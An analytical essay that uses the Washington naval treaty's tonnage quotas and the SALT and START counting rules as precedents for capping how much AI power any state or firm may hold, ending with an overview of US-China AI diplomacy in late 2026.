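# Naval tonnage ratios and strategic arms ceilings as precedents for capping AI power

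## The naval and nuclear ceilings and the proposal to cap AI power

Twice in the twentieth century, the strongest military powers agreed to numerical limits on the weapons they thought mattered most. From 1922, the leading naval powers limited the total weight of their battleships. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the missiles, bombers and warheads each could use to strike the other's homeland. The last of the nuclear limits, set by the New START treaty, expired in February 2026. People who want to limit how much power any one state or company can gain from artificial intelligence (AI) cite both episodes as models.

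Each of these limits is a ceiling, a fixed maximum on how much of a counted thing a party may have. A working ceiling needs a unit of measurement, a list of exemptions, an allocation among the parties, a way to check compliance and terms for withdrawal. Naval and nuclear negotiators had to settle all of these, and anyone who wants to cap AI would have to settle them again for something very different from warships and nuclear weapons.

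### Battleships and strategic weapons

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, which was faster and usually less heavily armoured. Navies measured their strength by these ships because hardly any other kind of ship was likely to beat one in an open gun battle. The side with more of them could confine a weaker fleet to harbour and control the sea routes that trade and armies depended on. Capital ships were also few, very expensive and slow to build, so rivals could count them to get a fair idea of what a government had and what it was planning. The 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches.

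Financial pressure did much to bring governments to negotiate. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a US Navy history, describes a 1919 proposal by President Woodrow Wilson for more than 50 first-line vessels, enough to overtake the British fleet. Then the American economy fell into recession and voters turned against military spending. France and Italy had war damage to repair. Britain worried about the United States and Japan, which had kept building capital ships after the armistice. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, had his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, call a conference in Washington in November 1921, and five powers signed a treaty the following February. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of every capital ship, finished or not, that the treaty did not list to be kept or completed.

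A strategic nuclear weapon is one that can hit the other side's homeland from far away. In practice that means a warhead on an intercontinental missile, a submarine-launched missile, or a heavy bomber. The strategic treaties did not cover shorter-range "tactical" weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. As with capital ships, the two sides judged each other largely by numbers. But one missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target (known as MIRV), so the number of missiles and the number of warheads can differ greatly. When talks on the first START treaty began, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know*, each superpower had more than 10,000 warheads and launchers.

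Eight agreements make up the record, three for ships and five for nuclear forces.

| Agreement (year signed) | Parties | What it limited | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships and of aircraft carriers; size and guns of single ships | 1923–1936 |
| London Naval Treaty (1930) | The same five, though France and Italy stayed out of the new tonnage ceilings | Added total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 1930–1936 |
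| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | United States, Britain and Commonwealth countries, France | Size and guns of single ships, with no total tonnage | From 1937; due to run to 1942, overtaken by war in 1939 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, held near existing numbers | 1972–1977 |
| SALT II (1979) | United States, Soviet Union | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, due to fall to 2,250 | Never |
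| START I (1991) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads each | 1994–2009 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | United States, Russia | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | 2003–2011 |
| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads each | 2011–2026 |

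SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut the United States and Russia to about 3,000 warheads each and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Both countries ratified it, but neither carried it out.

SALT I expired in October 1977 and SALT II never became law, so no ceiling on strategic weapons was legally in force from then until December 1994. The United States and the Soviet Union still mostly kept to the SALT limits until 1986, as a matter of declared policy. None of the eight agreements was permanent. Seven had a fixed end date, and any party to the eighth, the Washington treaty, could end it at the close of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice.

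### Equal ceilings, ratios and share caps

A cap can take three forms, and people who invoke the precedents do not always say which one they have in mind.

- An equal ceiling gives every party the same number. New START worked this way, with 1,550 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,550 for Russia.
- A ratio sets the parties' ceilings in fixed proportion to one another. The Washington treaty's 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan is the standard case.
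- A share cap limits the fraction of the world's total that one actor may hold, so the permitted amount moves as the total moves.

None of the eight agreements used a share cap, but shares can be calculated from the naval quotas. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives each navy one tonnage quota for capital ships and another for aircraft carriers. The capital ship quotas sum to 1,715,000 tons, and each navy's share is its quota divided by that total.

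| | Capital ships (tons) | Share | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 | 28.7% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% | 135,000 | 28.7% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% | 81,000 | 17.2% |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 | 12.7% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% | 60,000 | 12.7% |
| Total | 1,715,000 | 100% | 471,000 | 100% |

Under the treaty's quotas, no navy was to have as much as a third of the five-power total in either class. That makes the treaty attractive to anyone worried about a single dominant actor, but the quotas covered only the five signatories, and other countries owned warships too. The quotas also governed replacement ships, so the navies would reach those shares only as they replaced old vessels. Of the ships the treaty allowed each navy to keep at the start, the British Empire had 580,450 tons, nearly a third of the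 five-power total, and the United States had 500,650 tons, about 28 percent.

The treaty fixed tonnages, and the shares followed from them. A cap on shares would have worked quite differently. If an actor may hold at most a fraction *s* of the total, and everyone else together holds *R*, the most it may hold is *sR*/(1 − *s*). With the American share of 30.6 percent and 1,190,000 tons in the other four navies, this gives the 525,000 tons the treaty allowed. If France then doubled its fleet to 350,000 tons, the American allowance would rise to about 602,000 tons, and the United States could build in response to a French programme that a fixed ceiling would have forbidden. If Britain instead scrapped its entire battle fleet, the American allowance would fall to about 293,000 tons, and the United States would have to scrap some 232,000 tons of ships because Britain had disarmed.

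A share cap therefore doesn't limit the total, so all holders can expand together and still comply. It also requires a minimum number of holders. With a 30 percent cap, there must be at least four. If only American and Soviet weapons had counted, no share cap below 50 percent could have worked, since one of the two countries would always have held at least half.

### What capping AI power means

A cap on AI power would limit the AI capability, or the computing power behind it, that any one state or firm may have, perhaps permanently. The proposal responds to the worry that AI could concentrate power. An actor far enough ahead in AI might be able to use its lead to gain military superiority, command of the economy or control over a government, even if its systems worked exactly as intended.

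All three forms of cap have an obvious AI version. Every major state might accept the same ceiling on the number of advanced AI chips within its borders. The United States, China and a group of other countries might accept ceilings in some ratio. Or a rule might bar any company from controlling more than, for instance, a fifth of the world's AI computing power. These illustrations all rest on the assumption that chips are the right thing to count. A cap could instead limit training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or some direct measure of what a model can do.

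Most draft AI treaties aim to pause AI for safety, which is different from capping each actor's share of AI power. A pause stops or slows the development of more capable systems because they may be dangerous, and in principle it ends when somebody shows how to build them safely. It does not limit concentration. If one company owned every large data center on Earth but trained nothing above the permitted size, it would comply fully with a pause while grossly violating a share cap. Conversely, ten evenly matched developers racing towards systems that none of them can control would satisfy any reasonable share cap while violating a pause. A pause can even entrench a leader by preserving its lead over the others.

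The 1922 treaty contained both a pause and a cap. The pause barred the parties, with listed exceptions, from laying down new capital ships for ten years from November 12, 1921. The cap set tonnage quotas that were to remain binding after the pause ended. An AI agreement could also combine the two, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

The naval and nuclear precedents are harder to apply to AI companies because only states were parties to those treaties. The Washington treaty did restrict what private shipyards could build, since it banned oversized warships built "within the jurisdiction of" any signatory, whoever the customer was. But it did not limit the power of the shipbuilders themselves, because nobody in 1922 feared that one would become a great power. A cap on AI companies would need such a limit, and governments would have to enforce it against firms they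 may regard as national assets.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding cap on any state's or firm's AI power is in force. The talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are about warning each other of accidents and misuse.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the countries would notify each other of AI-related security incidents. President Xi Jinping then visited the White House. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the US account, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)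 It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Meanwhile, President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. She argues that none of them is arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. That seems right, since the published terms set no numerical limit that either side could exceed.

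Before the November meetings, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plan for the two countries to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle restricts how a state may use its AI but doesn't limit how much it may have. Trump opposed global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

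The Shenzhen summit made no progress on nuclear ceilings either. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their declaration included no plan for arms control talks. China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives figures of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

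The United States imposes a hard limit on China's computing power by restricting the AI chips it can buy, but China never agreed to that limit and Washington accepts no matching one on itself. Bessent said the most advanced chip available to China under license was Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again in the week of the summit. AsiaOne reported that Bessent's stated aim is for American labs to keep their lead, which is close to the opposite of a share cap.

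On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even then, they would govern how a company checks its models without limiting how large the company could grow.

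Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main business left over for them is tariffs.

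## How warships were counted

None of the AI talks under way in 2026 has chosen a unit of measurement. Charles Evans Hughes proposed one in his opening address to the Washington conference. He wanted to measure navies by the total tonnage of their capital ships and allow smaller warships in proportion. His naval experts had advised him that this was a fair guide to relative strength. The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had already used the same unit to suggest ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hughes kept the Board's unit but wanted much lower ceilings.

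### Weight instead of guns or hulls

Hughes did not explain why he preferred weight to a count of ships or guns, but the fleets of 1922 make the reasons fairly clear. Italy kept four old battleships of 12,600 metric tons each, while Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood, more than three times as heavy. If each had counted as one ship, every navy would have had reason to replace its small ships with much larger ones. A count of heavy guns would have favoured slow, thinly armoured ships carrying as many guns as possible.

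Weight was a better measure because nearly everything that made a battleship powerful was heavy. Thicker armour and stronger engines both used up some of the permitted tonnage, so a limit on weight roughly limited all such features together. A unit for AI would likewise have to measure something that an actor needs whichever way it tries to increase capability.

Other navies could also estimate a ship's weight from outside. A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton of 2,240 pounds, the ton the treaty used. With measurements in feet, this gives

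displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × *C* / 35

where *C* is the fraction of that rectangular box that the hull fills. The treaty required each party to report the length, beam and draught of new capital ships and carriers, but not *C*. A hull 660 feet long and 106 feet wide that sits 30 feet deep comes to about 33,000 tons if *C* is 0.55 and about 36,000 if it is 0.60. The reported dimensions could therefore expose a wildly false figure but not a modest one.

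### Standard displacement

The usual measure of a warship's weight, "normal" displacement, included some of the fuel and supplies the ship could carry, but the amount varied from navy to navy. Hughes's proposal called for uniform rules but did not specify them. *Technical Problems* (Evening Post, 1922) reported that the conference's naval experts had agreed on a "standard ton" by January 4, 1922. The treaty defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, stores, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

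Excluding fuel was a compromise. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a naval history blog article, the obvious method was to weigh every ship with some fixed fraction of its fuel and supplies. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. An Italian ship built for short trips in the Mediterranean could have put the weight an American ship needed for oil into armour. Britain, with an empire to patrol, had the same interest as the Americans. Leaving fuel out removed most of the handicap, but not all, since bigger tanks still need a bigger hull.

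The new definition applied only to new ships. Ships already completed kept the tonnage their own navy had given them, converted from metric tons where necessary, so the parties' opening lists used no common measure. In 1929 a British member of parliament, Cyril Cobb, suggested remeasuring the older ships, which he said would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage. The Admiralty's spokesman replied that Britain's official Navy List gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty (Hansard (1929)).

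Even for new ships, the definition left a lot to each navy's judgment. Hansard (1931) records another member, Commander Bellairs, asking what the other powers assumed when they weighed a "fully manned" ship with its ammunition aboard. The Admiralty counted 320 pounds for each sailor and his belongings, but it did not know what figure other navies used, or how many shells and how much food and water they included.

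The weight of the crew hardly mattered. At 320 pounds each, the 1,314 men of the battleship Nelson came to 188 tons. Ammunition offered more room to reduce the counted weight. For one American battleship design of the late 1930s, Naval Gazing (2019) describes a counted supply of 75 rounds per main gun, with room for a "mobilization allowance" of another 55. Leaving out the allowance took 485 tons off the count. The designers took off roughly 400 more by not counting such things as peacetime boats and some of the drinking water, all with no real change to the ship. Together these omissions came to about 2.5 percent of a 35,000-ton battleship. The treaty counted whatever a ship was "intended" to carry in war, which seems to include a mobilization allowance.

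The 1930 London treaty extended standard displacement to all surface warships. It defined displacement separately for submarines, also excluding lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

### Total quotas and limits on single ships

Article IV capped the total tonnage of each navy's replacement capital ships. Articles V and VI limited each ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. Either kind of limit alone would have left a large gap. If the treaty had capped only total tonnage, the United States could have put its 525,000 tons into ten ships of 52,500 tons, each bigger than anything afloat, and the other navies would have felt bound to build ships as large. A limit on the size of each ship would not have stopped it from building as many 35,000-ton battleships as Congress would pay for.

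The two limits fit together exactly, because every capital ship quota is a multiple of 35,000.

| | Ships kept at the start | Their tonnage | Quota | Full-size ships the quota allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 5 |

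Hughes's opening figures of about 500,000 tons for the United States and 300,000 for Japan would not have divided evenly into full-size ships of 35,000 tons. The first would have allowed fourteen ships with 10,000 tons left over, and the second eight with 20,000.

The official British edition, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), includes a building schedule for each navy. In the American, British and Japanese schedules, each letter stands for one ship of 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain were to lay down ships C and D in 1931, finish them in 1934 and continue building until 1942, six years after the earliest date on which the treaty could end. By then the American and British battle fleets would each consist of 15 new ships, and the Japanese fleet of 9.

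France and Italy reserved the right to divide their quotas as they liked, so long as no ship exceeded 35,000 tons. Italy's schedule has 45,000 tons laid down in a single year, which required at least two ships. France later built the Dunkerque at 26,500 tons, and its quota had room for six ships of that size. Under their schedules, the three larger navies could not use tons saved on one ship to build an extra one, so their designers had good reason to go right up to the limit.

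Carriers followed the same pattern. The limit was 27,000 tons per ship, and the quotas of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan allowed exactly five, five and three ships of that size. France and Italy could each have two, with 6,000 tons left over. Any party could have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each if it stayed within its total. Ships of 10,000 tons or less did not count as carriers.

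### Keeping, scrapping and replacing ships

StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* points out that the treaty's list of ships to be kept limited their number as well as their weight. The list also let the negotiators account for differences in quality. According to a December 1921 cable reprinted in Papers Past's *Capital Ships*, the conference regarded the larger British tonnage as equal in value to the American because the British ships were less modern.

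The building schedules also divided ships into those from before and after Jutland, the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets. After a compromise that saved the new Japanese battleship Mutsu, the United States and Britain were each to have three post-Jutland ships and Japan two. The negotiators knew that an old battleship was worth less than a new one of the same tonnage.

The American schedule listed 28 ships for disposal, 13 of them unfinished. Hughes told the conference that his government had already spent over $330 million on the ships it was building. Disposal came in two stages:

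- Within six months of the treaty coming into force, a navy had to make the ship useless for war. It had to take out or destroy the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the ammunition, the rangefinders and the radio, along with either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines.
- Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. Each navy could keep only one capital ship at a time as a target.

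The American battleship Washington, launched in September 1921, was one of the unfinished ships. The navy struck it from its register two days after the treaty was signed and sank it as a target in November 1924, about three months before the deadline.

The ten-year pause in building, known as the naval holiday, had two main exceptions. Britain could build two ships, because it had no modern battleships under construction to match those the others were keeping, and France and Italy could build some tonnage from 1927. After the holiday, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building its successor when the old ship was 17. It had to begin disabling the old ship by the day the new one was finished. If a ship sank by accident, the navy could replace it at once.

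The London treaty of 1930 extended the holiday by five years, so the American and British ships scheduled for 1931 were not built on time. The long gap also badly damaged Britain's private battleship builders. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued unsuccessfully for slow, continuous construction instead of a holiday.

Because few new ships could be built, the rules for refits mattered a great deal. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship, but only for protection against air and submarine attack, such as bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo explosions or thicker deck armour to stop bombs. Side armour and the calibre and number of the main guns could not change, with some exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. Across the eighteen ships on the American list, the allowance came to 54,000 tons, about the weight of one and a half new battleships, and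 none of it counted against the replacement quota.

Deck armour that stops bombs also stops shells fired from long range, which fall steeply, so these refits improved ships for gun battles too. The parties disagreed about a cheaper improvement, altering the mountings so old guns could point higher and shoot farther. Naval Gazing reports that the United States at first thought the treaty forbade this but later did it anyway.

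### Ships built for other countries

Article XVIII barred the five parties from selling, giving or otherwise transferring a warship to any foreign navy, because a party could otherwise have evaded its ceiling by keeping warships in a sixth country's navy. Their shipyards could still build warships for countries outside the treaty, within the treaty's limits (Article XV). For such ships, Article XVI required the government concerned to tell the other parties when the contract was signed and when the keel was laid, and to give the ship's tonnage and dimensions.

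Article XVII of the treaty barred a party at war from using a warship that its yards were building for another country, or had finished but not delivered. Britain had done this in August 1914, when it seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire and put them into service as Agincourt and Erin. Both were on the British scrapping list in 1922. Article XIV barred parties from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

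Hughes had wanted tighter rules. His draft banned building any warship for a foreign customer. It also banned making parts of a capital ship, such as engines or hull sections, before the government had authorized the ship, which would have made it harder to stockpile parts for a sudden build-up. Neither ban appears in the final text, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States.

### Nelson, Lexington and Saratoga

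Britain's two new battleships, Nelson and Rodney, show how designers saved weight when every counted ton mattered. They put all nine 16-inch guns in front of the bridge, so that heavy armour had to cover a shorter length of ship, and accepted a modest speed of 23 knots. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* adds that they used stronger steel, aluminium for many interior fittings and fir instead of teak on the decks. If anything, they cut more weight than they needed to, because Nelson came out at about 33,300 tons, some 1,700 under the limit.

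The British also left the water in Nelson's torpedo protection out of the ship's standard displacement. The water filled a compartment inside the hull, behind an empty one, and was there to absorb a torpedo's explosion before it reached the ship's vital parts. The treaty excluded only fuel and reserve boiler water, and this water counts as boiler water only on a generous reading. Navypedia's *Nelson battleships* gives Nelson 33,313 tons standard but 41,250 tons with the "buoyancy spaces" filled. Fuel explains about half of the difference.

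The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga involved a bolder reading of the treaty. Both began as battlecruisers, and the treaty allowed the navy to finish them as carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A preliminary plan from 1922, held by the Naval Historical Center, shows a ship of 38,830 tons by the normal measure and 33,000 by the treaty's. But the actual ships needed about 36,000 tons. Halving the engine power would have reduced the weight but slowed the ships by some 7 knots, and the navy refused.

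The United States turned instead to the 3,000-ton refit allowance. That clause covered the reconstruction of "retained" ships and additions to "existing tonnage", terms that fit poorly with two unfinished carriers. The United States claimed the allowance anyway and listed both ships at 33,000 tons, and the other parties did not object. This kept 6,000 tons off the American total, nearly a quarter of the tonnage of a full-size carrier.

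### What tonnage left out

Tonnage reflected some qualities only indirectly. Speed depended on hull shape as well as the weight of the engines. The American battleships all made about 21 knots, while British capital ships ranged from 23 to 31 knots, according to NavWeaps' *How and why the "Standard Type" developed*. The faster ships could choose when to fight, but the American ships could manoeuvre as a single line, and total tonnage reflected neither advantage. Protection depended on the layout of armour as well as its weight. A designer who put thick plates over the magazines and engines, and none over the rest, got more useful protection from the same weight.

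Tonnage barely reflected fire control, the equipment that measured the distance to a moving target and calculated where to aim. This equipment determined how many shells hit, but it weighed very little next to the guns. In November 1942 the new American battleship Washington used radar to find Kirishima at night and fatally damaged it. Kirishima was one of the ten ships Japan had kept in 1922. No tonnage table would have shown Washington's radar, though the battle is a poor test of value per ton because Kirishima was also smaller and far older.

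Hughes had deliberately left naval aircraft unlimited. He explained in his proposal that a limit was not practicable because navies could readily adapt certain commercial aircraft. The treaty counted a carrier's weight but not the aircraft it carried. The Lexington-class carriers were designed for 78 aircraft, and by mid-1942 one of them, Saratoga, was carrying 90, all of types that entered service long after the treaty was signed.

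The gains from better engineering are easiest to see by comparing the two Washingtons, with Nelson between them.

| | Washington (launched 1921, never finished) | Nelson (1927) | Washington (1941) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement (tons) | 32,600 | 33,300 | 35,000 officially, about 36,600 as built |
| Main guns | Eight 16-inch | Nine 16-inch | Nine 16-inch |
| Speed (knots) | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Thickest side armour (inches) | 13.5 | 14 | 12 |
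| Thickest deck armour (inches) | 3.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | Eight 3-inch | Six 4.7-inch, eight 2-pounders | Twenty 5-inch, sixteen 1.1-inch, eighteen machine guns |

Heavy guns and side armour changed little in twenty years, but ships became much faster and much better defended against aircraft and long-range fire. The later Washington had 121,000 horsepower, about 2.7 times Nelson's 45,000, and was only a tenth heavier. It could have overtaken or outrun the earlier Washington, and would have stood a much better chance against air attack. By official tonnage, fifteen ships like the later Washington would have counted as only 7 percent more than fifteen like the earlier one.

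## How launchers and warheads were counted

Navies could estimate the weight of a rival's battleship by looking at it from outside. Missile warheads are harder to count, because a satellite can photograph a closed silo but can't see under the missile's nose cone. American and Soviet negotiators therefore began by counting silos and submarine launch tubes, and over the next four decades they moved towards counting warheads. Every agreement except the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had counting rules, which are agreed methods for deciding how much each weapon counts towards a ceiling.

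### SALT I: silos and submarine tubes

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 limited launchers. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, attributes this choice partly to what each side could monitor. Digging a silo takes months and requires a large excavation, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a shipyard. Satellites could observe both without on-site inspections, and they were used to check compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022).

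The agreement froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles by barring both sides from starting to build new ones after July 1, 1972. The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that this left the United States with 1,054 such launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618. The Soviet figure was an American estimate that included silos still under construction.

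Each side could add submarine launch tubes only if they replaced older launchers on land or at sea. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. When the 741st Soviet tube began sea trials, the Soviet Union had to start dismantling an older launcher. The combined totals of land and sea launchers therefore stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

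The agreement did not count bombers or mobile land-based launchers, though the United States warned that it would regard deploying the mobile launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The largest gap was that the agreement limited launchers but not the warheads on them. The State Department noted that the United States could still refit its silos for the Minuteman III missile and its submarines for the Poseidon, both of which carried several warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the number of American launchers had not changed since 1967, while the number of warheads on them was growing. The United States eventually had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, so 1,650 warheads counted as 550 launchers.

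The negotiators tried to stop either side from putting much larger missiles in existing silos by agreeing that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Read literally, this allowed a silo to become 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper, which would increase its volume by 52 percent. SALT II instead limited the growth in volume to 32 percent, the increase that results from making a silo 15 percent wider without making it deeper.

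### SALT II: missiles tested with several warheads

SALT II, signed in 1979, still counted launchers but added bombers and set lower ceilings for the weapons that worried the negotiators most. The treaty text, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets four ceilings for each side, each inside the one before:

- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981
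- 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles (those with several warheads) and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles
- 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles

The Soviet declaration of June 1979 (Federation of American Scientists 1979) lists 950 submarine tubes and 156 heavy bombers. Lowenthal gives 1,398 land-based launchers for that December, which brings the total to about 2,500. To meet the overall ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 250. The ceilings on MIRVed missiles were much looser. The Soviet Union declared 608 MIRVed launchers on land and 144 at sea, so it could have added 212 on land alone.

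Satellite images could not show which silos held MIRVed missiles, so the negotiators counted by type. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of a type built for it. Americans summed up this rule as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". Test flights were much easier to observe than the contents of a silo, because radar could follow the warheads as the missile released them.

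The rule was hard to apply to two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which had 180 silos between them. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976 that all 180 were of the type associated with the MIRVed SS-19. American intelligence believed some held the older SS-11, which was not MIRVed, but had no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators said most of the missiles were the older ones and asked for the two fields to be treated as a special case. Under the final treaty, all the launchers there count as MIRVed.

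Under the treaty, every aeroplane of a heavy bomber type counted unless it had features, visible from outside, showing that it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same type as its Myasishchev bombers and promised to add such features to them within six months of the treaty taking effect.

SALT II froze the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile at the most that type had carried in tests, and allowed up to ten on one new type. It did not cap the total number of warheads, so a country could in theory have put 8,200 on its 820 land-based MIRVed launchers.

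Counting launchers also left spare missiles outside the ceilings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* complained that this almost invited breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the limits, and described a Soviet exercise in reloading SS-18 silos. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, but it did not limit how many a country could keep elsewhere.

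### START I: a fixed number for each type

In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed limiting warheads directly, to 5,000 for each side, with no more than 2,500 on land-based missiles. Lowenthal worked out the effect of these limits if each missile were counted as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with.

| Missile | Number deployed | Warheads reportedly aboard | Warheads at the tested maximum |
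|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

If every missile counted as fully loaded, the Minuteman IIIs alone would have exceeded the proposed limit on land-based warheads, although the number they actually carried was well below it. Lowenthal also saw a perverse incentive for countries to load their missiles fully, since each would count as full regardless.

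START I, signed in 1991, made a compromise between counting launchers and counting warheads. The two sides agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and wrote it into a shared data base. To get the official total, they multiplied:

accountable warheads = Σ (deployed missiles or bombers of each type × warheads attributed to that type)

Each deployed launcher counted as holding a missile, whether or not it did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the attributed number was in most cases the tested maximum. The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the ceilings for each side, which applied in full seven years after the treaty took effect:

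| What counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| of which heavy land-based missiles | 154 |
| Attributed warheads | 6,000 |
| of which on all land-based and submarine missiles | 4,900 |
| of which on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 |
| of which on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |
| Total throw-weight of missiles | 3,600 metric tons |

The two limits on heavy missiles fit together exactly, since 154 missiles with ten warheads each carry 1,540.

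Throw-weight was the nearest nuclear equivalent of a warship's tonnage. It is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. It indicates how many warheads a missile could carry, even if it carries fewer. Lowenthal's figures for 1982 come to about 4,500 metric tons for the Soviet land-based missiles and 1,000 for the American ones, so the limit of 3,600 metric tons mainly restricted Soviet forces.

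The treaty also used throw-weight to stop a country from testing a big new missile with a single warhead and then counting it as carrying only one. For most new types, the number of warheads attributed to each missile had to be at least 40 percent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five warheads, since 40 percent of 2,000 is 800, and 800 divided by 150 is about 5.3.

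A party could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types by removing warheads, which negotiators called downloading. The danger was that it could later upload the stored warheads, putting them back on the missiles. START I therefore limited downloading to 1,250 warheads in total and, for most missile types, to four per missile. If a party removed more than two warheads from each missile, it had to destroy the platforms that had held them and fit new platforms.

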